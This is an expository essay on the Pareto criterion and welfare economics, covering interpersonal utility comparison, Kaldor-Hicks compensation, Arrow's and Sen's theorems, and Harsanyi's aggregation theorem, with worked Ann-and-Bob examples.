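# The Pareto criterion as a guide to policy when stakeholders disagree and their utilities cannot be compared

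## The decision problem and its terms

The Pareto criterion is a rule for comparing options that affect more than one person. It ranks option A above option B if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and is a standard starting point in welfare economics and in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking. Much of its appeal is that it requires knowing only how each person ranks A and B, not whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

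A planner is whoever must choose one policy for a whole group. It could be a government, a firm, or the designer of an AI system that many people will use. The stakeholders are the people or organizations whose preferences over the policies count. They want different things and hold different beliefs about how the world works. The planner does not know which of those beliefs are right and has no accepted way of weighing one stakeholder's gain against another's loss.

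### States, policies and preferences

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". In his example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states (egg good, egg rotten), and each option has a consequence in each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the other five eggs, but the saucer has to be washed either way. Savage called each option an act and identified it with its list of consequences, one per state.

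A policy is an act whose consequences affect a whole group. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) set the problem up this way, with each outcome specifying everything relevant to every agent.

A cook who is unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelet can split each state in two, one for each answer. Similarly, a planner who does not know whether a new tax will slow investment can have each state specify which of the rival economic theories is true. The scheme also covers plans that unfold over time, because Savage counted a whole contingent plan as one act ("break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast"). A moratorium that lapses when certain evidence arrives is therefore a single policy.

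Savage admitted that planning one's whole life in this way would be "utterly ridiculous". In practice people reason within small worlds that they pick by judgment, and he could not give general criteria for picking them. This is a problem for groups, because the parties to a real dispute may not agree on which states are possible. Gilboa and colleagues assume that all agents agree on the possible states, even when they disagree about the odds.

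A person prefers one act to another, in Savage's sense, if they would choose it when only those two were on offer. His first postulate is that such preferences form an ordering: the person can rank any two acts, and the rankings never run in a circle. He meant this mainly as a standard of consistency for one's own decisions, and only secondarily as a prediction of what people do. Someone who satisfies all of his postulates ranks acts by *subjective expected utility*. For stakeholder $i$ and policy $f$ (with finitely many states) this is

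$$U_i(f)=\sum_{s} p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)),$$

where $u_i$ measures how much $i$ likes each outcome and $p_i(s)$ is the probability that $i$ assigns to state $s$. The resulting ranking is the stakeholder's *ex ante* preference, the one they hold before anyone knows the state. It has two ingredients, tastes (in $u_i$) and beliefs (in $p_i$), and a planner who sees only that Ann prefers one policy to another cannot tell how much each contributed.

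Savage derived both tastes and beliefs from choices among acts, so the split between them can be read as an artefact of the formula, with probabilities that have no meaning of their own. Gilboa and colleagues find that reading coherent but unhelpful. They point out that someone planning to retire to Greenland would want an expert's estimate of how far the ice cover will warm, and would value it because it is not purely subjective. They also cite the game theorist Robert Aumann, who observed that it makes sense to ask an expert about probabilities but not about what one's tastes should be. Economists usually hold that tastes, unlike beliefs, cannot be mistaken.

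### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One policy *Pareto dominates* another if no stakeholder prefers the second and at least one prefers the first. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of available policies that no other available policy dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two principles that a planner might adopt on this basis. Under the weak Pareto principle, the planner must prefer a policy when every stakeholder strictly prefers it. The strong principle also covers cases in which some stakeholders are indifferent, as long as somebody strictly prefers the policy and nobody objects. (The names confuse people. The strong principle is the more demanding one for the planner, because it settles more pairs.)

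Suppose Ann and Bob face a proposed reform that succeeds in state 1 and fails in state 2, and both think the two states equally likely. The alternatives to the reform are to keep the status quo or to impose a moratorium. Ann's and Bob's utilities are as follows.

| Policy | Ann: state 1, state 2 | Ann: expected | Bob: state 1, state 2 | Bob: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 4, 4 | 4 | 6, 6 | 6 |
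| Reform | 8, 2 | 5 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Moratorium | 3, 3 | 3 | 5, 5 | 5 |

Ann and Bob both strictly prefer the status quo to the moratorium, so even the weak principle rules the moratorium out. Reform also dominates the moratorium, but only under the strong principle, because Ann gains while Bob is indifferent. Neither the status quo nor reform dominates the other, because Ann prefers reform and Bob prefers the status quo. These two policies make up the frontier.

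Reform dominates the moratorium *ex ante*, based on the preferences Ann and Bob hold before they know whether it will succeed, but it does not dominate in either state once the outcome is known. If the reform succeeds, Bob gets 4 instead of the 5 he would have had under the moratorium. If it fails, Ann gets 2 instead of 3. An *ex post* evaluation starts from these outcomes in each state and weights the states by the planner's own probabilities, and its result may conflict with what Ann and Bob preferred in advance.

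Ann's ranking also depends on the probability $p$ she assigns to success. Reform is worth $8p + 2(1-p)$ to her, which exceeds the status quo's 4 only when $p$ is above one third. At $p = 1/4$ reform is worth 3.5, so Ann, like Bob, prefers the status quo. The status quo then dominates both alternatives and is the only option on the frontier, although nobody's tastes have changed.

Adding up the numbers goes beyond dominance, and whether the totals mean anything depends on what the numbers measure. With the original odds, the status quo scores $4+6=10$ and reform scores $5+5=10$, which looks like a tie.

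### What the utility numbers measure

A utility function is *ordinal* if only the order of its values is meaningful. Ordinal utility over outcomes is not enough to determine choices under uncertainty. If Ann's 8 were a 5, she would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but reform would average 3.5 and she would oppose it. Ranking risky policies therefore requires a *cardinal* utility function, in which the sizes of the gaps between values are also meaningful.

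John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how choices among lotteries can give the gaps a meaning, which Harsanyi (2008) states in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. A person's gain in moving from A to A′ exceeds their gain in moving from B to B′ exactly when they prefer a fifty-fifty lottery between A′ and B to one between B′ and A. Calling the step from 4 to 8 larger for Ann than the step from 2 to 4 therefore means only that she prefers an even chance of 8 or 2 to a sure 4. Critics including Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls have objected that such numbers merely express attitudes to gambling and have no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed, but the objection is a good reason not to read the gaps as amounts of felt satisfaction.

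Lottery choices determine these numbers only up to a choice of scale and zero point. Ann's best outcome has utility 8, her worst 2 and the status quo 4, so she is indifferent between the status quo and a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability one third and the worst otherwise, because $\tfrac13\cdot 8+\tfrac23\cdot 2=4$. Her preferences determine that probability, so any other numbers that represent them by expected utility must also put the status quo a third of the way up from worst to best. Denti (2015) uses this observation in *Expected Utility* to give a short proof that if $U$ and $V$ both represent a person's preferences by expected utility, then $V=\alpha U+\beta$ for some positive $\alpha$ and some $\beta$, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related.

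The temperature analogy does not extend to comparisons between people. Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same thing, and someone can put both thermometers in one bucket of water. Ann's utility scale comes from her choices among lotteries and Bob's from his, and none of those choices sets an exchange rate between the two scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this cardinal measurability with no interpersonal comparability. It means that the planner may multiply each person's utilities by a different positive constant, and add a different constant to each, without losing or gaining any information.

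So the planner is free to double Ann's numbers, or Bob's. The sums of expected utilities come out like this.

| Policy | Original scales | Ann's doubled | Bob's doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Reform | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Moratorium | 8 | 11 | 13 |

Reform wins 15 to 14 in one case, and the status quo wins 16 to 15 in the other. All three columns describe the same two people with the same preferences and beliefs, so the apparent tie at 10 resulted only from an arbitrary choice of notation.

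The Pareto frontier, meanwhile, is the same in every column. To see why, replace each $U_i$ by $a_iU_i+b_i$ with $a_i>0$. The difference between two policies for stakeholder $i$ becomes

$$a_i\,[\,U_i(f)-U_i(g)\,].$$

The constant $b_i$ cancels from the difference, and multiplying by a positive $a_i$ doesn't change its sign. Dominance depends only on the sign of each stakeholder's difference, so rescaling doesn't affect it. A sum of the differences, however, gives person $i$ the weight $a_i$. In the example, reform is ahead by $a_{\text{Ann}}-a_{\text{Bob}}$, so the choice of units determines which option wins.

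The maximin rule, which picks the policy whose worst-off person is best off, also requires comparing utilities between people. Harsanyi separates comparisons of utility *differences* (does Ann gain more than Bob loses?) from comparisons of utility *levels* (is Ann worse off than Bob?). Adding utilities requires comparing differences, while maximin requires comparing levels. Applied to expected utilities on the original scales, maximin selects reform, where the lower figure is 5, over the status quo, where it is 4. Adding 3 to all of Ann's utilities changes nothing about her preferences, but the lower figure becomes 6 for the status quo and stays at 5 for reform, so maximin then selects the status quo.

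Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a complete collective ranking can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed that the result still holds when utilities are cardinal but cannot be compared between people.

Scholars disagree about how far utilities are incomparable. Harsanyi thought that economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty, since people compare utilities all the time, for instance when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In his view, such a judgment can be meaningful even if it may be mistaken. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that at least crude comparisons are possible. If one family is healthy and safe and another is dying of haemorrhagic fever, few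 would dispute which is better off. Both points seem right, but neither helps much with Ann and Bob, whose gain and loss are not obviously different in size. A planner can grant that some comparisons are meaningful and still have none that the stakeholders would accept in this case.

### Three questions about unanimity

Debates about the Pareto criterion often conflate three questions that have different answers. One is how much unanimity can settle. Here it eliminated the moratorium but left the ranking incomplete.

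Another question is whether unanimity deserves respect when beliefs differ. Rescaling utilities does not change the Pareto frontier, but changing Ann's odds did, so errors in the stakeholders' beliefs can affect which options the criterion rules out. When Ann puts the probability of success at one quarter and Bob still puts it at one half, their agreement on the status quo looks harmless, since Bob would prefer the status quo at any odds that left success possible. Gilboa and colleagues find unanimity less compelling when it exists only because the parties hold beliefs that cannot all be right.

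The Pareto criterion does not settle the choice when stakeholders disagree, as they do between the status quo and reform. Pivato notes that if no comparison between persons is possible, all Pareto-efficient outcomes are equally desirable socially. Lionel Robbins, an economist, thought his profession should stop there and leave the rest to politics. Bargaining theorists instead use rules that select a point on the Pareto frontier from non-comparable utilities, and they defend those rules by the properties of the procedure. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the old claim that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons of welfare is refuted in its narrow form, but argues that a broader version survives. A planner can therefore select a single policy from the frontier without comparing Ann's welfare with Bob's, but the selection rule needs a justification that the Pareto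 criterion does not supply.

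## What the Pareto criterion settles when utilities cannot be compared

Economists usually trace their reluctance to compare people's utilities to Lionel Robbins. Many English economists of his day defended redistribution by arguing that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total utility. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) objected to extending this reasoning from one person to comparisons between people. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at given prices can ask A or watch what A does, but they have no similar way to settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income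 as members of an inferior one. He wrote that we might call this claim hateful but could not show that it was false.

On the usual account, which Pivato follows, economists may recommend only Pareto improvements on the status quo and must leave every other choice to politics. Robbins himself was stricter in one respect, though looser in another. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, points out that Robbins wanted to keep all value judgements out of economics, which excludes Pareto recommendations too. Abram Bergson, one of the first after Pareto to see what the principle could do, openly called it a "value proposition".

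Yet Robbins did not want people to stop making comparisons. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 comment in which he called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism". He asked only that economists admit where the assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction comes from, since its justification is "more ethical than scientific". Later economists therefore contributed at least as much as he did to the rule that bears his name.

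### How often everyone agrees

The Pareto criterion does not rank trade-offs, in which somebody gains and somebody else loses. Hicks (1939) wrote in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that a change with losers cannot count as an increase in social satisfaction without a common measure of satisfaction, and he saw no unambiguous one. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* concludes that if even one person loses, economists cannot say anything about social utility.

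A simple calculation shows how quickly agreement disappears. Suppose each of $n$ people prefers either of two policies with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that they all prefer the same one is

$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^n = 2^{\,1-n},$$

which is 1 in 2 for two people and 1 in 512 for ten. A longer menu doesn't help much. With ten people and twenty policies, a given policy has 19 rivals, and each rival dominates it with probability 1 in 1,024. The chance that any of them does is therefore below 2 percent, so on average more than 98 percent of the menu lies on the Pareto frontier.

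The coin-flip model treats preferences as independent, so it understates agreement on matters such as a working water supply, which almost everybody prefers to a broken one. But planners seldom consider proposals that everyone dislikes, and the proposals they do consider tend to have both supporters and opponents. Miller (2025), in *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics*, makes this point about company directors who are supposed to serve employees, customers, creditors and suppliers as well as shareholders. What is good for one of these groups is virtually never good for all of them.

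### Hypothetical compensation

Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor tried to rank trade-offs without comparing utilities. Their standard example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that Roy Harrod had argued the community gained overall only if one treats the people affected as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied that no such assumption was necessary. It was enough that the gainers could have compensated the landowners in full and still come out ahead. This condition is the *Kaldor-Hicks test*. Kaldor saw the decision to actually pay compensation as a political question.

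If the gainers do pay, the reform and the payment together are an ordinary Pareto improvement, and the test adds nothing. If they don't, the landowners are poorer, and calling the result an improvement means deciding that their loss matters less than the gain to others. Pareto seems to have seen this, since in an 1894 article he counted compensation only if it was carried out (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou 1999). Hicks was also uneasy that uncompensated reforms had "accumulated a roll of victims", and he urged economists to consider every reform together with some scheme of compensation, including any output that would be lost because of the scheme.

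The test also has a logical defect, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. Suppose a reform changes the mix of goods that an economy produces. Ann values a loaf of bread as much as two bottles of wine, so her utility is twice her loaves plus her bottles. Bob values a bottle as much as two loaves, so his utility is the number of loaves he has plus twice the number of bottles.

| Situation | Ann has | Bob has | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
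|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 bread | 2 bread, 2 wine | 4 | 6 |
| Reform | 2 bread, 2 wine | 2 wine | 6 | 4 |
| Reform, then Ann gives Bob 1 wine | 2 bread, 1 wine | 3 wine | 5 | 6 |
| Status quo, then Bob gives Ann 1 bread | 3 bread | 1 bread, 2 wine | 6 | 5 |

Ann gains from the reform and Bob loses. The reform passes the test because Ann could then give Bob one bottle, which would restore his original 6 and leave her with 5, more than the 4 she started with. Once the reform is in place, repealing it also passes. Bob gains from repeal and could then give Ann a loaf, which would restore her 6 and leave him with 5 instead of 4. The test therefore ranks each situation above the other, even though it never adds Ann's numbers to Bob's.

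To fix this, Scitovsky required that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail it. Neither the reform nor its repeal qualifies. The third row of the table does qualify as an improvement on the status quo, because no way of sharing out the status quo's four loaves and two bottles gives Ann at least 5 and Bob at least 6. But that row uses the same goods as the reform. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Paul Samuelson concluded that one must compare everything each situation makes possible. By his standard, a reform is better only if, for every way of sharing out the old goods, some way of sharing out the new ones would leave everyone better off. That standard doesn't rank the reform against the status quo here, because Ann would have 10 with all the status quo's goods and 8 with all the reform's, while Bob would have 8 and 10.

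The reversal cannot happen with a single good, because then gainers can more than compensate losers only if the total has grown. Feldman notes that measures in money are also consistent when relative prices stay fixed, as cost-benefit studies usually assume. That assumption may be accurate enough for small projects. But measuring in money still involves a comparison between people. Pivato objects that willingness to pay favours the rich, who tend to give up a dollar more easily, so a wealthy minority can outbid a poor majority that cares more.

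### Declaring the rest a tie

Another way to complete the ranking is the *Pareto extension rule*, under which one policy is better than another if it dominates it, and the two are equally good if neither dominates. The rule ranks every pair and never produces a cycle of strict preferences, but its ties are not transitive. Policy A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A is better than C.

In the earlier example, the status quo has an expected utility of 4 for Ann and 6 for Bob, and the moratorium has 3 for Ann and 5 for Bob. Suppose we add a harsher reform worth 5 to Ann and 4.5 to Bob. Ann prefers it to both of the other policies and Bob prefers either of them to it, so the rule counts it as equal to each. But the status quo is better than the moratorium, so the harsher reform can't be exactly as good as both. The rule would also still count the harsher reform as equal to the status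 quo if it improved slightly for both people, to 5.1 for Ann and 4.6 for Bob. It makes more sense to say that the harsher reform is unranked against the status quo and the moratorium.

The rule also gives everybody a veto. If Bob alone prefers the status quo to a reform, the reform cannot rank above it, even if a million other people want the reform badly. Allan Gibbard showed that vetoes arise under any rule that keeps the rest of Arrow's conditions but requires only strict preference to be transitive. Under such a rule, there is always a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each block the others when they don't. The group may be one person or a few, but if the rule treats everyone alike, it is the whole population.

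The Pareto criterion is also difficult to apply when some stakeholders cannot compare two options. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2024) shows a problem with counting these stakeholders as raising no objection. It uses an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin in which three people might exist, and anyone who would be absent from one of two worlds cannot compare those worlds.

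| World | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | absent |
| v | 1 | absent | 2 |
| w | absent | 2 | 1 |

Person 1 prefers u to v and is the only one able to compare them, so u counts as better. By the same reasoning, person 3's preference makes v better than w, and person 2's makes w better than u, so the ranking forms a cycle. Sakamoto proves that cycles remain possible even if a change counts as better only when everyone except one person strictly prefers it. Cycles also arise with living people whose preferences have gaps, such as someone who cannot say whether a career in scholarship would be better than one in art. Avoiding these cycles requires letting one person's inability to compare two options block a change that everyone else wants.

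### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Kenneth Arrow's theorem explains why these repairs keep failing. It concerns rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return a collective ranking. With at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all of the following conditions:

- *Collective rationality*: the collective ranking covers every pair and is transitive, so if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
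- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no one person's strict preferences always prevail.

The core of the proof is short. Say that a group is decisive if the collective ranking follows it on any pair over which its members agree, even when everybody else disagrees. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts G and H, and suppose people rank three options like this, best first:

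| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G | x, y, z |
| H | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

G and H both prefer y to z, so y ranks above z collectively. If y also ranks above x, then H prevails on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, x ranks at least as high as y and therefore above z. Only G prefers x to z, so G prevails alone. Either way, a smaller group wins despite everyone else's opposition. By independence, it wins on that pair whatever anyone thinks of the third option, and a similar argument shows that it also decides every other pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

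Strict Paretians can reject this argument at the comparison of x and y, because they are willing to leave that pair unranked. The Pareto extension rule blocks the next step, because it can rank x and y as equal and y as better than z without ranking x as better than z.

Arrow's rules use only each person's ranking of the options, not the strength of their preferences. Sen's extension lets a rule use every utility number, but because the numbers are not comparable between people, the collective ranking must stay the same when each person's utilities are separately multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Independence still requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities for those two. Suppose Ann's utility is 5 for reform and 4 for the status quo. Subtracting 4 turns these into 1 and 0. If her utility for reform were 500, subtracting 4 and dividing by 496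 would also give 1 and 0. The size of the gap is meaningful only relative to a third option, which independence excludes. The rule can therefore use only which of the two options she prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Every approach that goes on to choose a policy has to give something up.

| Approach | What it gives up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity alone | A ranking of every pair | Trade-offs stay unranked |
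| Pareto extension rule | Transitive ties | Everyone has a veto |
| Majority voting on options that lie along a line | Unrestricted domain | Cycles can return when preferences do not fit the line |
| Bargaining and normalisation rules | Independence | Third options affect the result |
| Utilitarian and maximin rules | Non-comparability | Someone must defend the comparisons |
| Quality-of-life indices | Utility as the basis of choice | Someone must defend the weights in the index |

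The table omits the Kaldor-Hicks test because the test can rank each of two situations above the other, which breaks a more elementary requirement. Hardly anyone would accept a dictator, but some theorists do restrict the Pareto condition, mainly when people's beliefs differ.

### Partial comparisons

Between full comparability and none lies a range of intermediate cases, which Sen began to explore in 1970. Suppose the planner accepts that utilities should be added but cannot settle on one exchange rate between Ann's scale and Bob's. The planner can still rule some rates out. Let policy $f$ rank above policy $g$ when

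$$\sum_i a_i\,[\,U_i(f)-U_i(g)\,]>0$$

for every set of weights $a_i$ that the planner regards as reasonable. If all positive weights are reasonable, this is just Pareto dominance, because a large enough weight on any loser would reverse the sign. If only one exchange rate is reasonable, it is ordinary utilitarianism. Suppose the planner thinks that a unit on Bob's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Ann's. Reform gives Ann 1 more than the status quo and Bob 1 less, so the two remain unranked. A reform that gave Ann 3 more and cost Bob 1 would rank higher, since Bob's loss is worth at most 2 of Ann's units.

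The narrower the range, the more the frontier shrinks. On a two-person frontier shaped like a quarter circle, where equal weights pick out the midpoint, about 87 percent of the frontier remains if the planner's exchange rate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A factor of two leaves about 41 percent, and a margin of 10 percent leaves about 6 percent. Crude comparisons therefore rule out the most lopsided policies but leave the contested ones in the middle.

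Pivato reaches more optimistic conclusions. He compares how well off particular kinds of people would be in particular circumstances, and allows many of these comparisons to have no answer. He requires only that the comparisons respect each person's own preferences and that, for any two people, whatever situation one is in, there is some situation in which the other would be clearly better off and another in which they would be clearly worse off. He finds that even very weak assumptions can single out a fairly small part of the frontier. He thinks such comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. He also thinks people already have some ability to make them. Someone who says she was happier at university than at school is comparing two versions of herself with different tastes, and it would be odd if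 people could make such comparisons only within their own lives.

Robbins would have replied that all this depends on value judgements. The visitor with his theory of caste could reject the planner's range of exchange rates as easily as a single rate, and no observation would prove him wrong. This seems right, although Mongin notes that a comparison might instead be a factual claim that nobody can test. But if Bergson was right about the Pareto principle, a planner who relies on unanimity alone also makes a value judgement. More people would accept that judgement than the planner's range. Few stakeholders reject the claim that a change is good if everyone wants it, whereas more of them, probably including Bob, would reject the claim that Bob's loss counts for at most twice Ann's.

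### Whether unranked means unchanged

Critics often complain that the Pareto criterion protects the status quo. Hicks gave an economic explanation: almost any reform changes prices, which harms either buyers or sellers, so no simple reform leaves everyone unharmed. Suppose a planner may act only when everyone prefers a reform to the status quo. If each of ten people is independently as likely to prefer the reform as not, the chance that all ten approve is 1 in 1,024.

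That conclusion depends on an extra rule: keep the status quo unless everyone prefers something else. The Pareto criterion has no such rule and treats the status quo as one policy among others. If Ann prefers reform and Bob prefers the status quo, either choice leaves one of them worse off than the other choice would have. If the reform had already been in place, the extra rule would have protected it just as strongly. There may be good reasons to favour existing arrangements, because people have made plans around them and changing them takes money and effort. But those reasons belong in the description of the outcomes, where they already affect what the stakeholders prefer, so there is no need for a separate veto to protect the status quo.

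A planner who moves freely between unranked policies can end up with one that is worse for everyone than the starting point. From the status quo, the planner could adopt the harsher reform and later replace it with the moratorium. Each step looks permissible because neither the old policy nor the new one dominates the other, but Ann and Bob would both have preferred to keep the status quo. The planner can avoid this by comparing all the available policies and discarding the dominated ones before making the first move, or by refusing to adopt any policy that is worse for everyone than one already given up.

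## Harsanyi's theorem and fairness objections when beliefs are shared

The Pareto criterion on its own leaves most trade-offs unranked. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a planner who follows the criterion and also ranks risky policies consistently must rank them by the sum of the stakeholders' utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Economists call this result Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

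### The premises

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. It has four premises:

- *Expected utility for each person*: every stakeholder ranks the lotteries by expected utility.
- *Expected utility for society*: the planner ranks the same lotteries by expected utility too, using some utility function $W$ of the planner's own.
- *Ex ante Pareto*: if every stakeholder finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner. If someone also strictly prefers it, so does the planner.
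- *Shared probabilities*: the stakeholders and the planner all accept the probabilities written into the lotteries.

It follows that there are positive weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every lottery $f$,

$$W(f)=\sum_i a_i\,U_i(f)+b.$$

None of the premises refers to addition. The first two are rules of consistency, and the third requires only that the planner go along with everyone when they all agree. The fourth is easy to overlook, but Pivato and Tchouante (2022) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that the theorem fails without it.

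Arrow's theorem does not rule this out. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, point out that Harsanyi restricts attention to expected-utility preferences and drops the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow wanted one rule for every combination of individual rankings, whereas Harsanyi takes the stakeholders' preferences as given. If those preferences changed, the weights could change too.

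### Lines that touch the frontier

The proof is easiest to see on a graph where each policy is a point, with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. In the earlier example, the status quo is at (4, 6), reform at (5, 5) and the moratorium at (3, 5). If the planner can also choose between policies at random, every point on the line segment between two policies becomes attainable. A fair coin toss between the status quo and reform gives (4.5, 5.5). The attainable set is then *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

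No attainable point is better for both people than a point on the frontier of such a set, so the attainable set does not overlap the region above and to the right of that frontier point. Since both are convex, a straight line through the point separates them. The line cannot slope upward, because it would then run into the region of better points. Its equation is therefore $a_AU_A+a_BU_B=k$ with no negative weights, and no attainable point has a weighted sum above $k$. So every point on a convex frontier maximises some weighted sum of utilities. Conversely, a policy that maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights must be on the frontier, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

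The first half of this can fail without randomisation. For example, no single policy dominates a compromise worth 4.4 to Ann and 5.4 to Bob, yet no weights make it the best option. It beats reform only if Bob's weight is more than 1.5 times Ann's, and it beats the status quo only if Ann's weight is more than 1.5 times Bob's, so it cannot beat both. Once coin tosses are allowed, the toss at (4.5, 5.5) dominates the compromise, which is then no longer on the frontier.

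Different points on the frontier may need different weights. Harsanyi's conclusion is stronger, because it gives the planner one set of weights for every comparison. To prove it, take any two lotteries $f$ and $g$ and record three numbers for a move from $g$ to $f$: Ann's gain, Bob's gain and the planner's loss. Expected utilities average when lotteries are mixed, so the set of all such triples is convex. By the Pareto premise no triple has three positive entries, since that would mean the planner disliked a change that both Ann and Bob wanted. A plane through the origin therefore separates the triples from the region where all three entries are positive, which gives non-negative numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, not all zero, with

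$$a\,[U_A(f)-U_A(g)]+b\,[U_B(f)-U_B(g)]-c\,[W(f)-W(g)]\le 0$$

for every pair. Swapping $f$ and $g$ flips every sign, so the expression must equal zero. As long as Ann and Bob agree on at least one strict preference, $c$ cannot be zero, and dividing by it shows that every difference in $W$ is the same weighted sum of differences in $U_A$ and $U_B$. The argument works for any number of people, and the strong form of the Pareto premise allows all the weights to be positive.

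### What the weights mean

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose the planner ranks options by $U_A+U_B$. If we double all of Ann's utilities, her preferences stay the same, but the planner's same ranking is now represented by $\tfrac12U_A+U_B$. Equal weights therefore don't show that the planner treats people equally.

On the original scales, a planner who strictly prefers reform to the status quo must give Ann more weight than Bob, and a planner with the opposite preference must give Bob more weight. Both satisfy all four premises. The theorem implies that planners who rank every option are already using some exchange rate between Ann's and Bob's utilities, but it gives no reason to think the rate is right. The rate need not even express a view about well-being, since it could reflect how many votes Ann has.

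This matters in applied work, where economists often cite Harsanyi when they average utilities across a population. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey give a case with two groups of equal size in which tripling one group's utilities reverses the result, much as doubling Ann's or Bob's did earlier. Some rules fix the weights by convention, but the convention must itself be justified.

A planner can avoid committing to a single exchange rate by allowing some pairs of policies to go unranked. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon studied planners and stakeholders who each hold a set of utility functions and prefer one lottery to another only when it scores higher on every function in their set. They found that, under the Pareto principle, each of the planner's functions must be a weighted sum of functions that the stakeholders hold. This is close to the earlier idea of ranking two policies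 only when every reasonable exchange rate ranks them the same way.

Such a planner might still ignore some of the stakeholders' doubts. If Ann prefers policy A to policy B and Bob cannot decide, the ordinary Pareto principle does not apply. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) add the condition that when no stakeholder finds B at least as good as A, the planner must not find it so either. They prove, by a separation argument like the one above, that the planner must then consider every combination of the stakeholders' utility functions. If Bob is torn between two views of his own interests, the planner must not discard either. The condition doesn't force the planner to rank A above B, so it avoids the cycles that arise when undecided people count as having no objection.

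### Whether the result is utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham held that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Harsanyi believed he had given that view a new foundation. Amartya Sen disagreed, calling the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", and the economist John Weymark later developed this criticism. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves separates two complaints within it. One is that the theorem leaves the weights open, and the other concerns what is being added.

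Harsanyi's utility numbers come from choices among lotteries, and well-being might be something else. Suppose Ann's and Bob's well-being can be measured on a common scale, and each ranks lotteries by the expected *square root* of their own well-being, because they dislike risk. Compare two outcomes:

| Outcome | Ann's well-being | Bob's well-being | Total well-being | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
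| Unequal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Equal | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

A planner who adds Harsanyi's utilities with equal weights chooses the equal outcome, while Bentham would choose the unequal one. Weymark added that the planner's formula is a sum partly because of how the utilities are represented as numbers. Squaring everyone's utility numbers would preserve their rankings of the lotteries, but the formula would no longer be a plain sum.

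Harsanyi found this hard to take seriously. He asked what Sen gained by refusing to call these utilities welfare if he accepted that a rational planner maximises a weighted sum of them. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but thinks he was entitled to. She argues that early utilitarians never settled what it means for one improvement in a person's life to be twice as large as another, so "well-being" had no precise scale for Harsanyi to confuse with his own. Lottery choices are one way to supply such a scale, and she describes the dispute as a "semantic storm in a teacup". Sen would say that introspection already gives us a rough sense of welfare gaps, but Greaves's point is that this sense may not be precise enough to tell Harsanyi's scale from its rivals.

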